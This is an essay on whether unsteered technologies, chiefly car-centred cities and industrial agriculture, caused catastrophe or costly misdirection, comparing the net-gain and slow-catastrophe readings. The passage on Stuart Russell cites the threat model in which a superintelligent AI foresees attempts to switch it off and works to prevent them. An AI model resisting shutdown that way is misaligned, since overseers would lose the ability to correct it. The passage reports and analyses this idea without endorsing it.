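# Did technologies that escaped steering cause catastrophe or costly misdirection, and what does the record say about AI?

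## Two readings of the historical record

Technological drift is change that arises as many technologies interact, with results that nobody chose and few institutions can control. The American political theorist Langdon Winner described it in his 1977 book *Autonomous Technology*, along with reverse adaptation, in which people adjust their goals to suit the technical means they have. Writers have drawn opposite conclusions from much the same facts about technologies that nobody steered. In the net-gain reading, these technologies did harm, but societies noticed and reduced it, and the gains were larger throughout. On this view, the usual outcome is costly misdirection, meaning damage that a society can still mostly repair. In the slow-catastrophe reading, the damage already amounts to a catastrophe, meaning very large harm that the people affected cannot undo within about a lifetime, and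 most of them overlook it because it comes gradually and affects nearly everyone at once.

### The net-gain reading

The National Academy of Sciences gave the shortest version in a report on technology assessment that Winner quoted in his book. The report maintained that the benefits of technical advance "on the whole, vastly outweigh all the injuries" it had caused and still caused. Winner thought such sentences had become a ritual oath that anyone even mildly critical of technology had to swear before saying more. The oath offered no argument for the claim, but Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley, tried to supply one.

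Days after the accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania, Wildavsky's *Trial Without Error* (1979) attacked the idea that nobody should introduce a technology without a guarantee against mishap. Wildavsky argued that people find out what is dangerous by making mistakes, so a rule that forbids mistakes also stops the learning. First models are rarely reliable. Early users bear the consequences, and later users get the repaired version, provided that nobody halts development before then. He thought the steam engine would never have passed a no-error test.

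*Searching for Safety* (1988) developed this into a theory with three premises, which Short (1990) sets out in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*. The first is that nobody can be certain in advance what a new thing will do. The second is that the same things can be both safe and dangerous, so nobody can simply pick out the safe ones. In the interview *Aaron Wildavsky*, Wildavsky told Phillips that chlorinated water, for example, contains a weak carcinogen but also spares people the diseases of untreated water. The third is that the stability of a whole society depends on letting its parts take risks and sometimes fail.

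Wildavsky then compared two strategies. Anticipation means identifying a danger beforehand and preventing it, usually through central regulation. Resilience means building up general resources such as wealth, knowledge and organisation, and using them to recover from whatever goes wrong. He accepted anticipation where people know what will happen and when, and have a remedy that does less harm than the danger itself. He thought people seldom know this much. He told Phillips that he had looked for any development in his lifetime on the scale of the computer revolution or nuclear warfare that someone had predicted, and had found none.

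Wildavsky relied most on evidence of the long improvement in health. In *Richer is Safer* (1981), he claimed that almost every increase in wealth between 1870 and 1970 came with an increase in safety from accident and disease. In a later article for Econlib, Aaron and Adam Wildavsky reported that American deaths from all causes fell from about 1,622 per 100,000 people a year in 1900–04 to 840 in 2003, and infant deaths from 140 per 1,000 live births in 1900 to 7 in 2002. Society kept getting safer over that century even as new hazards entered it, so Wildavsky concluded that the safety benefits of new things must outweigh their dangers.

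The figures are solid, but the inference from them is weaker. A national death rate combines the effects of everything, so it can show that the overall result was good without showing that any particular technology was. The benefits of clean water and better food could outweigh the harm from many other technologies. Katzman (1988), in a friendly review of *Searching for Safety*, called the abolition of plague, famine and widespread infant death irrefutable, but doubted that additional wealth still makes people safer, since people in relatively poor Utah lived much longer than people in wealthier Nevada. Short made the more damaging point that many of the "new" hazards were old ones scientists had only just discovered, and that part of the fall in mortality probably came from public-health monitoring, which governments might never have set up had they followed Wildavsky's preferences. If so,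 anticipation deserves some of the credit that Wildavsky gave to resilience.

Wildavsky also limited his own argument in ways that matter for drift. In his 1979 letter, he made resilience in energy depend on variety and wrote that he would want to limit nuclear power if it had any prospect of dominating the industry. A year earlier, in *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) had conceded that where the slightest error could spread through a whole system and cause catastrophe, people need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover. Together, these concessions imply that trial and error works as long as errors stay survivable and alternatives stay in use. A technology that has driven out its alternatives, or whose harm appears decades late, does not meet those conditions. The argument is therefore strong for a boiler or a food additive and much weaker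 for the atmosphere. Wildavsky himself was relaxed about the atmosphere. He told Phillips that global warming and global cooling were both distinct possibilities, and that biotechnology would help farmers cope with either.

Hannah Ritchie, a researcher at the data publication Our World in Data, holds a current version of the net-gain reading that relies much less on markets. Her 2023 essay in Scientific American, *The World Solved Acid Rain. We Can Also Solve Climate Change*, uses acid rain to show that past calls for action did bring change. Our World in Data calls acid rain "an environmental problem we've solved" in Europe and North America, after countries cut their sulphur dioxide emissions. According to Positive News' *Not the end of the world*, her book puts such repairs beside human gains such as the fall in child mortality. Almost half of all children died before the age of five some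 two centuries ago, and about 4% do now.

Ritchie and Wildavsky agree on the balance but disagree on how it came about. Wildavsky credited decentralised experiment and the wealth it produces, while Ritchie's cases are ones in which governments recognised a specific harm and acted on it. Her cases show that societies can correct a technology when they try, so they do not support leaving one alone. She also does not claim that every trend is good. 80,000 Hours' *Hannah Ritchie on why it makes sense to be optimistic* includes her worry about the state of biodiversity among its topics.

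### The slow-catastrophe reading

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul gave the bleakest verdict on where modern technology leads. His subject was "technique", the whole body of efficient methods in a society, organisational as well as mechanical. In a passage that Winner quotes, he wrote that technique "cannot be otherwise than totalitarian", because it becomes truly efficient only by absorbing an enormous range of phenomena. On this view, the harm is the absorption itself, not a side effect that a regulator could filter out, and it goes on even when every device works as its makers hoped. This would explain why so few people raise an alarm. It also makes the verdict very hard to test, because a falling death rate does not count against it and it is unclear what evidence would.

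Ivan Illich, a priest turned social critic, made a claim that comes closer to being checkable. Illich (1973) argued in *Energy and Equity* that machine power improves the conditions for social progress up to a certain amount per person and damages society beyond it. Above that threshold, more energy means less equality, because control over the energy passes to the experts and organisations that manage it. He placed this threshold below the one at which energy use wrecks the physical environment, so on his account abundant clean power would not prevent the social damage.

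Illich's worked example was traffic, which he divided into transit, powered by people's own muscles, and transport, powered by motors. He put the critical speed at about 15 miles per hour. Once some vehicles go faster than that, motor traffic takes over, and people who used to get about on their own power have to become customers. Illich called this a radical monopoly. He argued that everyone's daily range grows, but a small group gains real freedom of movement while the majority spend more of their lives on trips they did not want. Passengers then come to accept a country laid out around vehicles, which is very close to what Winner meant by reverse adaptation, the fitting of ends to the available means. Illich thought the pattern was general, and he made the same charge against medicine. C4SS's *The Thought of Ivan Illich* quotes his claim that an enterprise that grows past a certain point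 "frustrates the end for which it was originally designed".

Illich wrote as if the threshold were a quantity for researchers to find, yet he left the final decision to each community, which has to decide how much inequality and hurry it will accept in exchange for powerful machines. His theory therefore permits a town to knowingly accept a lot of both. His defenders can answer that people who grew up in a town built for cars never had the chance to choose an alternative, so their acceptance proves little. That is a fair answer, but it leaves no obvious way to tell a bad choice from one that a critic merely dislikes.

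The other difficulty is his forecast that rich countries might collapse into a "sociocultural energy coma" before they could choke on their own waste. Fifty years later they still hold elections and fight over energy policy, so either the forecast failed or the condition is milder than the word "coma" suggests. Illich thought a political process could still set limits on energy use, though countries already past the threshold would go through something like drug withdrawal. He was therefore describing a very large but reversible harm, which falls somewhat short of catastrophe in the strict sense.

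### Russell's comparison: an industry as a machine

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, comes to the slow-catastrophe reading from artificial intelligence. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) describes what he calls the standard model of AI, in which designers give a system a fixed objective and the system optimises it. People find it very hard to specify objectives completely and correctly, and a capable optimiser will sacrifice whatever they leave out. Russell sees the same design in shareholder capitalism, where society has told corporations to maximise returns and has left the environment out of the instruction.

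In an interview with John Thornhill of the Financial Times, republished by the NZ Herald, Russell compared the fossil fuel industry to an AI system with the fixed objective of maximising profit, "and it has won". He argued that the industry has human components but functions as a machine, and that it has outwitted the rest of humanity. His argument does not depend on anyone acting maliciously. In his 2021 Reith Lectures, as quoted by Buteau, he called it daft to blame an optimising machine for pursuing the objective someone gave it.

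The comparison may not hold, because an industry consists of people, who can resign, leak documents or vote against their employer's interests. Russell's best answer comes from his more recent remarks about AI companies. *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition* (Gardels, 2026) reports a conversation in which he described chief executives who are terrified of what they are building but carry on because investors would fire anyone who paused alone. If oil executives are in the same position, one who acted on a troubled conscience would be replaced, and the company's output would stay the same. This seems right for a single company but is less convincing for a whole industry, since the same people are also citizens who can back a rule that binds every company at once.

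Regulation is the larger problem for Russell's argument. Thornhill's article itself mentions carbon taxes, which add the missing item to an industry's objective from outside while the industry is still operating. The superintelligent machine that Russell fears would not allow this. IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* explains that such a machine would foresee an attempt to switch it off and try to prevent it, since it could not reach its objective once off. For an industry to have "won" in that sense, it would have to keep legislators from ever changing its incentives. An industry that eventually has to pay a carbon tax has lost, even if its lobbyists weaken the tax or delay it long enough to do enormous damage.

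The industry also has rivals in the sellers of other kinds of energy, who help because they profit when coal and oil lose market share. Competition among oil companies does not help much, because they all pursue the same thing. But an oil company that really maximises profit will switch to selling something else once that pays better.

Planned economies are evidence against the part of the argument that blames profit. The Wildavskys' Econlib article calls the former communist countries of Central Europe and the Soviet Union the most polluted in the world, and says that they used two to four times as much energy and material per unit of output as capitalist countries. Their industries did not answer to shareholders. Illich, too, expected high energy use to degrade social relations under either system. Russell could reply that a production quota is also a fixed objective, and that it omits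 clean air just as profit does. I don't think this reply saves the argument about profit, because it blames any powerful organisation that has a narrow target, and profit is only one such target.

 

"Outwitted" is doubtful as well, because customers got heat, light and transport for their money. Whether they lost overall depends on how the harm compares with those benefits, which is disputed. Russell's comparison still explains how a harm that hardly anyone wants can persist for decades, but it does not show that the harm is catastrophic.

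### Where the readings part

Some of the disagreement is over whether slow harm counts in full. Wildavsky thought it foolish to give up substantial benefits to avoid remote and tiny risks. He also argued that people who worry choose what to fear in order to defend a way of life, so egalitarians who distrust corporations will find industrial chemicals frightening. This may well explain who worries, but it explains complacency equally well and has no bearing on whether the worriers are right. The tables Wildavsky used count deaths, so they omit the harms Illich described, such as losing an hour a day or the ability to walk to work. Better measurement could settle how much harm a low dose of a chemical does over fifty years, but not whether lost independence should be counted.

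Whether a technology's benefits offset its harms depends partly on who receives each. Wildavsky's test was net benefit across society, and Short objected that this ignores fairness to those who suffer from other people's errors. The debate also confuses a technology's total effect with the effect of adding more of it. The total benefits of motor power may vastly exceed the injuries even if the latest additions to it do more harm than good. In that case, the National Academy of Sciences and Illich could both be right, and the useful question for any technology is at what point in its growth further additions became harmful on balance.

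Some apparent corrections may only have moved the harm. The claim that acid rain is solved covers Europe and North America. Ritchie's colleagues present it as a lesson that could help other countries clean their air faster, which suggests the problem remains elsewhere. Short adds that technologically advanced countries have profited from exploiting the resources and people of poorer ones. Wildavsky himself warned that suppressing a risk in one place often shifts it to another. A correction is therefore real only if total harm fell, including harm from substitutes and harm in the places that took over production.

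The hardest disagreement to resolve is over whether the worst effects have arrived. Death rates measure harm that has already happened. Katzman, who sympathized with Wildavsky, granted that pessimists could say it was too early to judge nuclear weapons and chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Short feared that centuries of abuse might be bringing the biosphere near a threshold beyond which it could not recover. Ritchie's answer on climate, as Positive News reports it, is that a target such as 1.5°C is not a cliff edge and every tenth of a degree counts. That is a sound point about targets, but it leaves open whether the climate or an ecosystem has thresholds of its own, which trial and error would find only by crossing them.

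## The car-centred city

A car-centred city is laid out so that most residents have little choice but to drive. It is a good first case for comparing the two readings because harm from cars is easier to trace than harm to an ecosystem. Collisions happen within seconds of their cause, and governments count the deaths. The beginnings of the car-centred city are also unusually well documented in the United States.

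### How motorists won the street

Before 1920, American pedestrians crossed streets wherever they wished, walked in the roadway and let their children play there, and the law was on their side. *When Cities Treated Cars as Dangerous Intruders*, adapted from Norton's *Fighting Traffic* (2008), quotes a New York traffic judge who said in 1923 that nobody had an inherent right to run a car, and that driving was a privilege the state could restrict or withdraw. Juries usually favoured the pedestrian, and police tended to blame the driver. When cities painted crosswalks, most people ignored them, and in Kansas City women hit policemen with parasols for trying to keep them out of the road.

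Under these customs, a driver who avoided hitting people could barely move through a crowded district. Cars could go fast there only if the street changed. Winner called this kind of requirement a technological imperative.

Car sales then fell in 1923 and 1924, especially in cities. *Fighting traffic*, Norton's 2002 doctoral thesis, describes how automotive interests blamed the slump on prevailing ideas about safety, congestion and the purpose of streets, and began working together to change those ideas. They called themselves "motordom", paid for safety education in schools, and shifted the blame for casualties from the car to reckless drivers and careless pedestrians. By 1930, according to the University of Virginia (2006), Americans routinely used "jaywalker" for people doing things in the street that had once been perfectly acceptable.

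The campaign also changed traffic engineering. The leading engineers of the early 1920s had condemned the car as a waste of scarce street space. Motordom funded new traffic institutions and chose the experts who ran them. These experts treated road space as a commodity that motorists bought and cities should supply on demand.

Norton denies that this was a natural evolution, the choice of a democratic majority or the product of a free market, though he allows in his thesis that the change was partly an adaptation to the growing number of cars. He has good evidence that a campaign took place, but it is harder to show that it was decisive. Much of the opposition he quotes comes from judges, editors and newspaper letter writers, who may not have spoken for the households buying cars. *Car harm* (Miner, Smith and colleagues, 2024), a review of the damage done by motor traffic, also notes that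 dozens of countries built suburbs, wider streets and motorways after the Second World War. A campaign in American cities in the 1920s can explain only part of this construction.

The organisers wanted customers and room to drive. Nothing in Norton's account suggests that they planned the metropolitan region that existed fifty years later, where a teenager cannot reach a shop without a lift. Probably, organised interests campaigned deliberately and won control of the streets, and many separate decisions then produced a city that nobody had designed as a whole.

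### From priority to dependence

Zoning was one source of those decisions. New York adopted a citywide code in 1916, the Supreme Court upheld zoning in 1926, and American codes commonly put houses, shops and workplaces in separate districts. This had the benefit of keeping factories away from homes, but it often put shops beyond walking distance.

Parking minimums, rules that require a builder to provide a set number of spaces, pushed buildings further apart. Columbus, Ohio, had one for apartment buildings in 1923, and most American cities followed after 1945. A parking space with its share of the aisle takes up roughly 300 square feet. If a code requires four spaces for every thousand square feet of shop, the owner has to pave more land than the shop covers. Drivers park free, while everyone, including customers who came on foot, pays for the land through prices and rents.

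Highway funding added a feedback loop. Automotive interests had agreed to support petrol taxes to pay for roads, and by 1930 state highways funded mostly by these taxes were entering cities. In 1956 Congress applied the same principle nationally, with a fund that used fuel taxes to pay 90% of the cost of interstate highways. More driving brought in more revenue, which paid for more roads and made it practical to live further out. Federal mortgage guarantees meanwhile helped white families in particular to move to the suburbs.

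At that point people drove because other people drove. Miner and colleagues report that about 48% of American children walked or cycled to school in the 1970s, compared with 10.7% in 2017. Parents in several countries said that traffic made the walk too dangerous, so they drove, and each trip added to the traffic. Illich's term "radical monopoly" fits this fairly well, because even a family that refused to own a car still had to live in a town shaped by other people's cars.

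### When a measure of delay became the goal

The 1965 Highway Capacity Manual introduced "level of service" as a way for traffic engineers to judge how well a road was working. Grades run from A for free-flowing traffic to F for breakdown, and at intersections they depend on how long vehicles wait. According to Transportation for America's *More on the engineering metric that has an outsize impact* (2016), states adopted the measure quickly, partly because it suited the aim of building interstates. The campaign group adds that no planning or design rule required agencies to use it. Engineers also graded roads on forecast traffic, so a road that worked well could get a failing grade because of the traffic expected in twenty years.

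A grade like this describes a junction reasonably well, but it did more damage as a test of whether a city should build something. California's environmental law requires public agencies to study the effects of new projects, and they traditionally counted extra delay to motorists as an environmental impact. The Governor's Office of Land Use and Climate Innovation's *SB 743 Frequently Asked Questions* describes what followed.

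Residents of a new block of flats on an empty lot in a busy neighbourhood could walk to many places, but their few car trips would pass through crowded junctions and might push one over the limit. The developer then had to pay for wider roads, turn lanes or new signals. The same flats at the edge of town would generate far more driving, but could pass because the roads there were emptier. Builders therefore had a reason to build where people drove most. A bus lane had a similar problem if it slowed the cars beside it.

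People travel to reach jobs, shops and each other, and fast-moving vehicles are one means of doing so. Level of service measured only how freely vehicles moved. It ignored how many people each vehicle carried and how far away their destinations had become. Planners who worked to improve the grade could therefore make a city harder to get around and record the result as an improvement. This is reverse adaptation in Winner's sense. It required only a number that was easy to calculate and a rule that attached consequences to it, not bad intentions.

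A 2013 law, SB 743, led California to replace delay with vehicle miles travelled, the amount of driving a project adds. Agencies had to use the new measure from July 2020. It favours the flats in the busy neighbourhood over the ones at the edge of town. Housing within half a mile of public transport can usually skip the analysis.

Level of service, the old measure, has survived outside the environmental review. Barbour, Volker and Kaeppelin surveyed local planning directors for *Can We Align VMT and LOS Analysis and Mitigation* (2024), and Caltrans, the state transport department, summarises the answers in *The Role of Level of Service in Post-SB 743 California* (2024). Of the jurisdictions that responded, 83% still required a level-of-service study before permitting a development, and only 15% had reduced their requirements. About a quarter thought developers were now paying much more in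 total because they had to satisfy both measures.

The change has hardly begun elsewhere in the country. The National Academies' *Traffic Capacity Level of Service* (2025) found that state transport departments, with few exceptions, still design roads to a target grade, usually D in busy urban areas and C in rural ones.

The people who apply the rule can also keep following it out of habit after it has ended. After a driver killed a man outside a San Francisco primary school in November 2021, the city's transport agency promised to remove a traffic lane from the street, then dropped that part of the plan the next summer. Streetsblog's *SFMTA Rolling Back Planned Safety Measures on Franklin* (2022) blamed engineers who were still thinking in terms of level of service. The accusation is informed but unproven, since Streetsblog campaigns against car-centred planning and presented this only as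 the apparent cause.

Californians have not started driving less overall. They drove a record 344.0 billion miles in 2023, according to Lao and Yang (2026) in *Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Daily and Per Capita VMT in California*. Driving per person is moving away from the state's 2045 goal of 29% below the 2001 level, according to Caltrans' *California VMT Data*. In the counties with the most urban jobs, driving per person settled 10–12% below its 2019 level, but Lao and Yang link that to remote work. These figures don't show that the new measure failed, because it applies to new projects, while nearly all Californians live and work in places built under the old one, and a pandemic disrupted travel in the middle of the period.

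### Why wider roads did not cure congestion

Level of service had a further problem, which is that its standard remedy often did not work even on its own terms. Duranton and Turner (2011), in *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion*, measured how much driving increases when an American metropolitan area gains road space. Their basic equation relates the logarithm of distance driven, Q, to the logarithm of lane-kilometres, R:

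ln Q = a + ρ ln R + other city characteristics

The coefficient ρ is the percentage by which driving rises when lane-kilometres rise by 1%. If ρ were 0, new lanes would spread the same traffic more thinly, whereas at 1, driving grows in proportion to road space and lanes stay as full as before. For interstate highways in metropolitan areas, the estimate is about 1.

Causation might run the other way, since governments may build roads where traffic is already growing. Duranton and Turner therefore predicted each area's highways from three old sets of routes: major exploring expeditions between 1835 and 1850, the main railways of 1898, and an early plan for the interstate system. These routes influenced where highways were built but should not have otherwise affected how much people later drove. That assumption is open to some doubt, because railways also shaped cities in other ways. However,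 comparisons between cities, and of the same cities over time, gave similar results.

The extra traffic came from residents who drove more, from commercial vehicles and from people who moved to places with good roads. Little of it was diverted from other roads. The result seems to hold outside America. City Observatory's *The Fundamental, Global Law of Road Congestion* reports nearly identical estimates for Japan and for the 545 largest European cities.

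New trips have some value to the people who make them, so a road that fills up is still useful, even though it does not provide the promised relief from congestion. New lanes explain only a small part of the growth in driving. Between 1983 and 2003, interstate lane-kilometres in the average metropolitan area rose by about 12%, while the distance driven on interstates there roughly doubled. Population growth and dependence on cars presumably account for much of the rest.

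Duranton and Turner also found no evidence that public transport changes the amount of driving. When one driver switches to the bus, the space she leaves on the road attracts another. If that is right, adding buses is not enough to reduce traffic in a car-centred city, which also has to reduce the space for cars or charge drivers to use it.

### Counting the dead

Miner and colleagues, who give the largest estimate of this harm, conclude that cars and the system around them have killed 60–80 million people since cars were invented. The annual toll is about 1.67 million, or one in 34 of all deaths. They searched two academic databases up to September 2023 and reviewed 409 academic works and 78 other reports. Their death toll combines figures from the Global Burden of Disease project, the World Health Organization (WHO) and other sources.

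| Cause | Deaths in 2019 | Deaths since the car's invention |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 1.30 million | 54–69 million |
| Air pollution from traffic | 0.25 million | 6.3–9 million |
| Lead from vehicles | 0.12 million | 0.9–5.7 million |
| Total | 1.67 million | 61–83 million |

Crashes make up more than four-fifths of the historical total and about 78% of the deaths in 2019. This affects how far to trust the estimate, because researchers count crash deaths directly but infer pollution deaths from exposure and risk. Even if the pollution and lead estimates were badly wrong, the toll would remain above 50 million. The widest uncertainty is in twentieth-century crash deaths, which Miner and colleagues put at 26–40 million. The lead figure includes batteries and paint as well as leaded petrol.

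"Car" is a loose label for these deaths. The crash figures also cover lorries, buses and motorcycles, and a city with no private cars would still need deliveries and buses. But the total leaves out deaths from inactivity, noise and deliberate violence, so Miner and colleagues regard it as conservative. They compare it with the 57–82 million deaths of the two world wars. The numbers are similar, but the wars killed that many people in about ten years, while traffic took more than a century.

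The larger omission is the benefits of motor vehicles. Miner and colleagues acknowledge that cars connect isolated places and help many disabled people get about, but they deliberately do not weigh harms against benefits, and they say they want their numbers to encourage political change. A full account would also include ambulances, cheaper food and access to better jobs, and would subtract the deaths that horses, trains or untreated illness would have caused instead. Their figure is a gross toll, so it cannot show that the world would have been better off without cars, which someone would need to show to refute Wildavsky.

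Nobody has a good figure for the benefits of car travel either. Duranton and Turner report that the average American household spent a combined 161 minutes a day in passenger vehicles in 2001 and covered 134 kilometres. Someone who thinks cars were a net gain can count this as an enormous amount of mobility. Illich would have counted much of it as compulsory, since in a compact town the same family could do its errands over a few kilometres. Both descriptions fit the same trips, so distance travelled is a poor measure of benefit.

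### What correction achieved

American roads have become much safer per mile driven. About 24 people died for every 100 million miles driven in 1921, and about 5.5 in 1966, the year Congress authorised federal safety standards for vehicles. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* lists a rate of 1.08 for 2014. Seat belts and better vehicles, roads and medical care all contributed. Wildavsky's trial and error worked here, with a good deal of help from regulators.

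The fall then stopped for a decade. Jalopnik's *Americans Killed Each Other On The Road A Little Less Often* reports that annual deaths rose from 36,355 in 2019 to 43,230 in 2021, then fell to an estimated 36,640 in 2025. The rate for 2025 was 1.10, slightly higher than in 2014. The latest figures are better. Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* reports 16,750 deaths in the first half of 2026 and a rate of 1.02. However, cyclist deaths rose by 4% in 2025, and the agency has delayed an automatic emergency braking requirement by two years.

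Deaths per mile also has a weakness much like that of level of service, because it measures how safe each mile is but not how many miles people have to drive. Americans drove about sixty times as far in 2025 as in 1921, so total deaths nearly tripled even though the rate fell by more than 95%. California's planning office attributes America's high death toll, more than twice that of other industrialised countries, largely to the distance Americans drive.

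The WHO estimated 1.19 million road deaths worldwide in 2021, about 5% fewer than in 2010, even though the number of vehicles grew fast over that period.

The Netherlands changed the street as well as the car. Dutch planners also made room for motor traffic after the war, and by the early 1970s more than 3,000 people a year were dying on the roads. Over 400 of those who died in 1971 were children. Parents and other campaigners formed Stop de Kindermoord ("Stop the Child Murder") and occupied streets in protest. The 1973 oil crisis gave the government a separate reason to discourage driving. Over the following decades, national and local authorities built separate cycle paths, slowed cars to walking pace on many residential streets and kept through traffic out of town centres. In recent years, annual road deaths have been below 800.

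Seat belts and better medicine cut deaths in every rich country, so street design accounts for only part of the decline. The Dutch did not give up cars. According to Miner and colleagues, the Netherlands still has more cars than Nigeria, which has twelve times the population. The correction changed where and how fast cars could go, and left people with other ways to travel.

Paris shows that a large city can still reduce its dependence on cars quickly. Since the early 2000s its mayors have closed riverside expressways to cars, removed parking spaces and built a large network of cycle lanes. A regional survey in 2022–23 found that people made about 11% of trips within the city by bicycle and about 4% by car. Nitrogen dioxide levels fell by roughly half between 2005 and 2024, partly because of stricter European engine standards. In the outer suburbs, however, the car is still the usual way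 to get around.

An earthquake in 1989 damaged San Francisco's elevated Central Freeway, and the city later removed the section through the Hayes Valley neighbourhood. In *Second Freeway Revolt*, Henderson credits community organising with the removal. The plan to repair the area still led to new disputes over how much parking its housing should have, which Henderson describes in *Freeway removed*.

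These cases suggest why some places changed and others did not. Dutch towns and central Paris were compact before the car arrived, so people could still reach their destinations after space was taken from traffic. A sprawling American suburb would have to move the destinations too, which is slower because buildings last far longer than road markings. Politics also helped in Paris, where many residents have no car and the suburban drivers who lose most from the mayor's policies cannot vote in city elections. The Dutch campaigners had a simple demand and a visible harm to point to, and the oil crisis came at the right time for them. California reformers had to change a technical standard that few voters had heard of, and most local governments kept the old one anyway.

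### Judging the case

The car bears on all four disputes between the net-gain and slow-catastrophe readings. One is whether people discount harm because it comes gradually. Each crash is sudden, but the deaths became ordinary. Crashes kill about 3,500 people a day worldwide, and a new product that did the same would cause an outcry. Americans in the 1920s were outraged by the deaths, which suggests that later indifference reflects habit more than a considered judgement that the benefits justified the deaths.

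It is unresolved whether the benefits of cars outweigh the harm overall, but both are plainly shared unfairly. Africa has the highest rate of crash deaths per person and one of the lowest rates of car ownership. Poor people drive less than rich people and are more likely to die in traffic. The first ambulances, buses and rural cars are easier to defend than the latest lane on an urban motorway, so the total benefit could be large even where further growth does harm.

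Some of the harm from cars has been corrected, and some has moved elsewhere. Dutch streets became safer without making anyone else's more dangerous. But workers dismantle old car batteries mainly in places with few cars, which exposes people to lead from cars they never used. Car dependence is still spreading to new cities, as *The cumulative death toll of global cultures of automobility* (2024) stresses, calling it a "slow-moving catastrophe".

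That spread makes it hard to say whether the worst has passed. Leaving aside the warming that transport causes, there is no known threshold beyond which a city with a car-centred layout cannot recover. Nobody can undo the deaths, and "misdirection" is a mild word for them, but the Dutch changed the layout of their cities within a working lifetime. The case therefore fits costly misdirection on an enormous scale better than catastrophe. However, the successful reversals came in places that were already dense, and no sprawling American metropolis has yet managed one.

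## Industrial agriculture

Industrial agriculture is farming that relies on machines, synthetic fertiliser, pesticides and a few high-yielding crop varieties, usually on large and specialised farms. Its benefits are easier to measure than those of the car, and probably much larger. Plant scientists eliminated one of its harms within two years, but another led to the loss of most of the Aral Sea in Central Asia.

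### A tomato bred for a machine

Winner (1980), in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, used the mechanical tomato harvester to show how a technology can reorganise an industry without anyone planning it. Researchers at the University of California began developing the machine in the late 1940s. It goes along each row once, cutting the plants, shaking the fruit loose and loading it for the cannery. Crews who picked by hand had gone through a field three or four times, leaving unripe fruit for later. Breeders produced hardier tomatoes that could withstand the machine's rough handling but were, according to Winner, less tasty. Changing the food to suit the equipment was a small-scale case of reverse adaptation. The loss of flavour may have mattered less because these tomatoes were canned.

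The effect on people was larger. A tomato harvester cost more than $50,000 and saved about five to seven dollars a ton, so it paid off only for growers with very large crops. California had around 4,000 tomato growers in the early 1960s and about 600 in 1973, although the state produced many more tomatoes. By the late 1970s mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs.

The tomato industry became concentrated without anyone needing to intend it. Friedland and Barton, who studied the controversy, concluded that the inventors of the harvester and the hard tomato had no such aim. The engineers wanted a harvester that worked, the breeders wanted fruit that would survive it, and each grower wanted lower costs. Growers who could not afford the machine then had to compete with those who could, and most of them left the industry. Winner argues that large growers had an advantage from the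 start, because agricultural research at public universities had favoured large agribusiness for decades.

A legal aid group, California Rural Legal Assistance, sued the university for spending public money to benefit a few private interests. The university answered that accepting this charge would mean ending all research with any practical use. That seems too strong. Even without a plot, the university had a choice, since it could also have worked on cheaper machines or on help for displaced workers.

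Some of the 32,000 jobs in Winner's figure might have disappeared, or moved to Mexico, even without the machine. Congress let the programme that brought Mexican farm workers to California expire at the end of 1964, so growers already expected to lose many of their pickers.

### Feeding half of humanity

Plants cannot use the nitrogen gas that makes up most of the air. In 1908 the German chemist Fritz Haber filed a patent for combining nitrogen with hydrogen to make ammonia, and Carl Bosch later made the process work on an industrial scale. Erisman et al. (2008), in *How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world*, estimate that fertiliser made from this ammonia fed 44% of the world's population in 2000 and 48% in 2008. A hectare of arable land supported 1.9 people in 1908 and 4.3 a century later.

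To calculate the percentages, Erisman et al. had to estimate how productivity would have changed without ammonia synthesis. They assumed that other improvements would still have raised it by 20% between 1950 and 2000. If people without synthetic nitrogen had found more ways to raise productivity, the share of the population that depends on synthetic nitrogen would be smaller. But the energy scientist Vaclav Smil put that share at about 40% at the end of the century, and Our World in Data's *How many people does synthetic fertilizer feed?* finds that published estimates tend to converge. Smil (1999) argued that the population could not have grown from 1.6 billion to 6 billion without ammonia synthesis.

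Nobody can now withdraw the fertiliser quickly without risking famine, which makes this dependence much harder to escape than a suburb's dependence on cars. Half of humanity would not necessarily have starved if the fertiliser had never existed, since people might have had fewer children or eaten less meat, which takes more nitrogen to produce than plant food does.

The same ammonia was used to make explosives, which Erisman et al. link to 100–150 million deaths in twentieth-century armed conflicts. The link is loose because armies had other ways to kill, but the ammonia did allow Germany to keep fighting in the First World War after a blockade cut off its imports of Chilean saltpetre.

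The other large gain came from the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yielding crop varieties through the developing world from the 1960s. *Two Blades of Grass* (Gollin, Hansen and Wingender, 2021) measured its effects across 90 countries. Breeders released improved wheat and rice early, while improved cassava and sorghum came later and helped less. The paper compared yields before and after each release with yields of crops that had no improved variety yet. It then used the mix of crops each country already grew to predict its gain, and checked whether countries with larger predicted gains also became richer.

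New varieties raised food crop yields by 44% between 1965 and 2010. A ten-year delay would have left average income in the developing world 17% lower in 2010. Higher yields also reduced adult mortality, and reduced infant mortality about twice as much. Birth rates fell even further, so the same delay would have made the population about 223 million larger. Farmers also used less land for crops than they would have without the new varieties.

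Gollin and colleagues also calculate that income would be only about half its present level without the Green Revolution, but they warn that this estimate is very uncertain and assumes nothing else would have taken the Green Revolution's place. The ten-year delay is a more believable comparison. Both estimates measure national income, which does not subtract the damage from polluted rivers or emptied aquifers.

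A separate study of more than 600,000 children in 37 countries supports the finding on mortality. UC San Diego's *Green Revolution Saved Over 100 Million Infant Lives in Developing World* reports that modern crop varieties cut infant mortality by 2.4 to 5.3 percentage points, from a baseline of 18%. That corresponds to about 3 to 6 million fewer infant deaths a year by 2000. The estimate for the whole developing world is less certain than the effect within the sample, but even a third of that estimate would be comparable to the annual number of road deaths.

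This evidence strongly supports the net-gain reading, but it does not fully support Wildavsky's version of it, because people deliberately sought the largest gains in modern farming, while most of the harms were by-products. Aid agencies and American foundations paid for the Green Revolution, partly out of fear that hungry peasants would turn to communism. They built research centres in the Philippines and Mexico, set them specific problems and gave the seeds away. Haber said in his Nobel lecture that his main aim was to meet a growing demand for food.

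### Dust on the Plains

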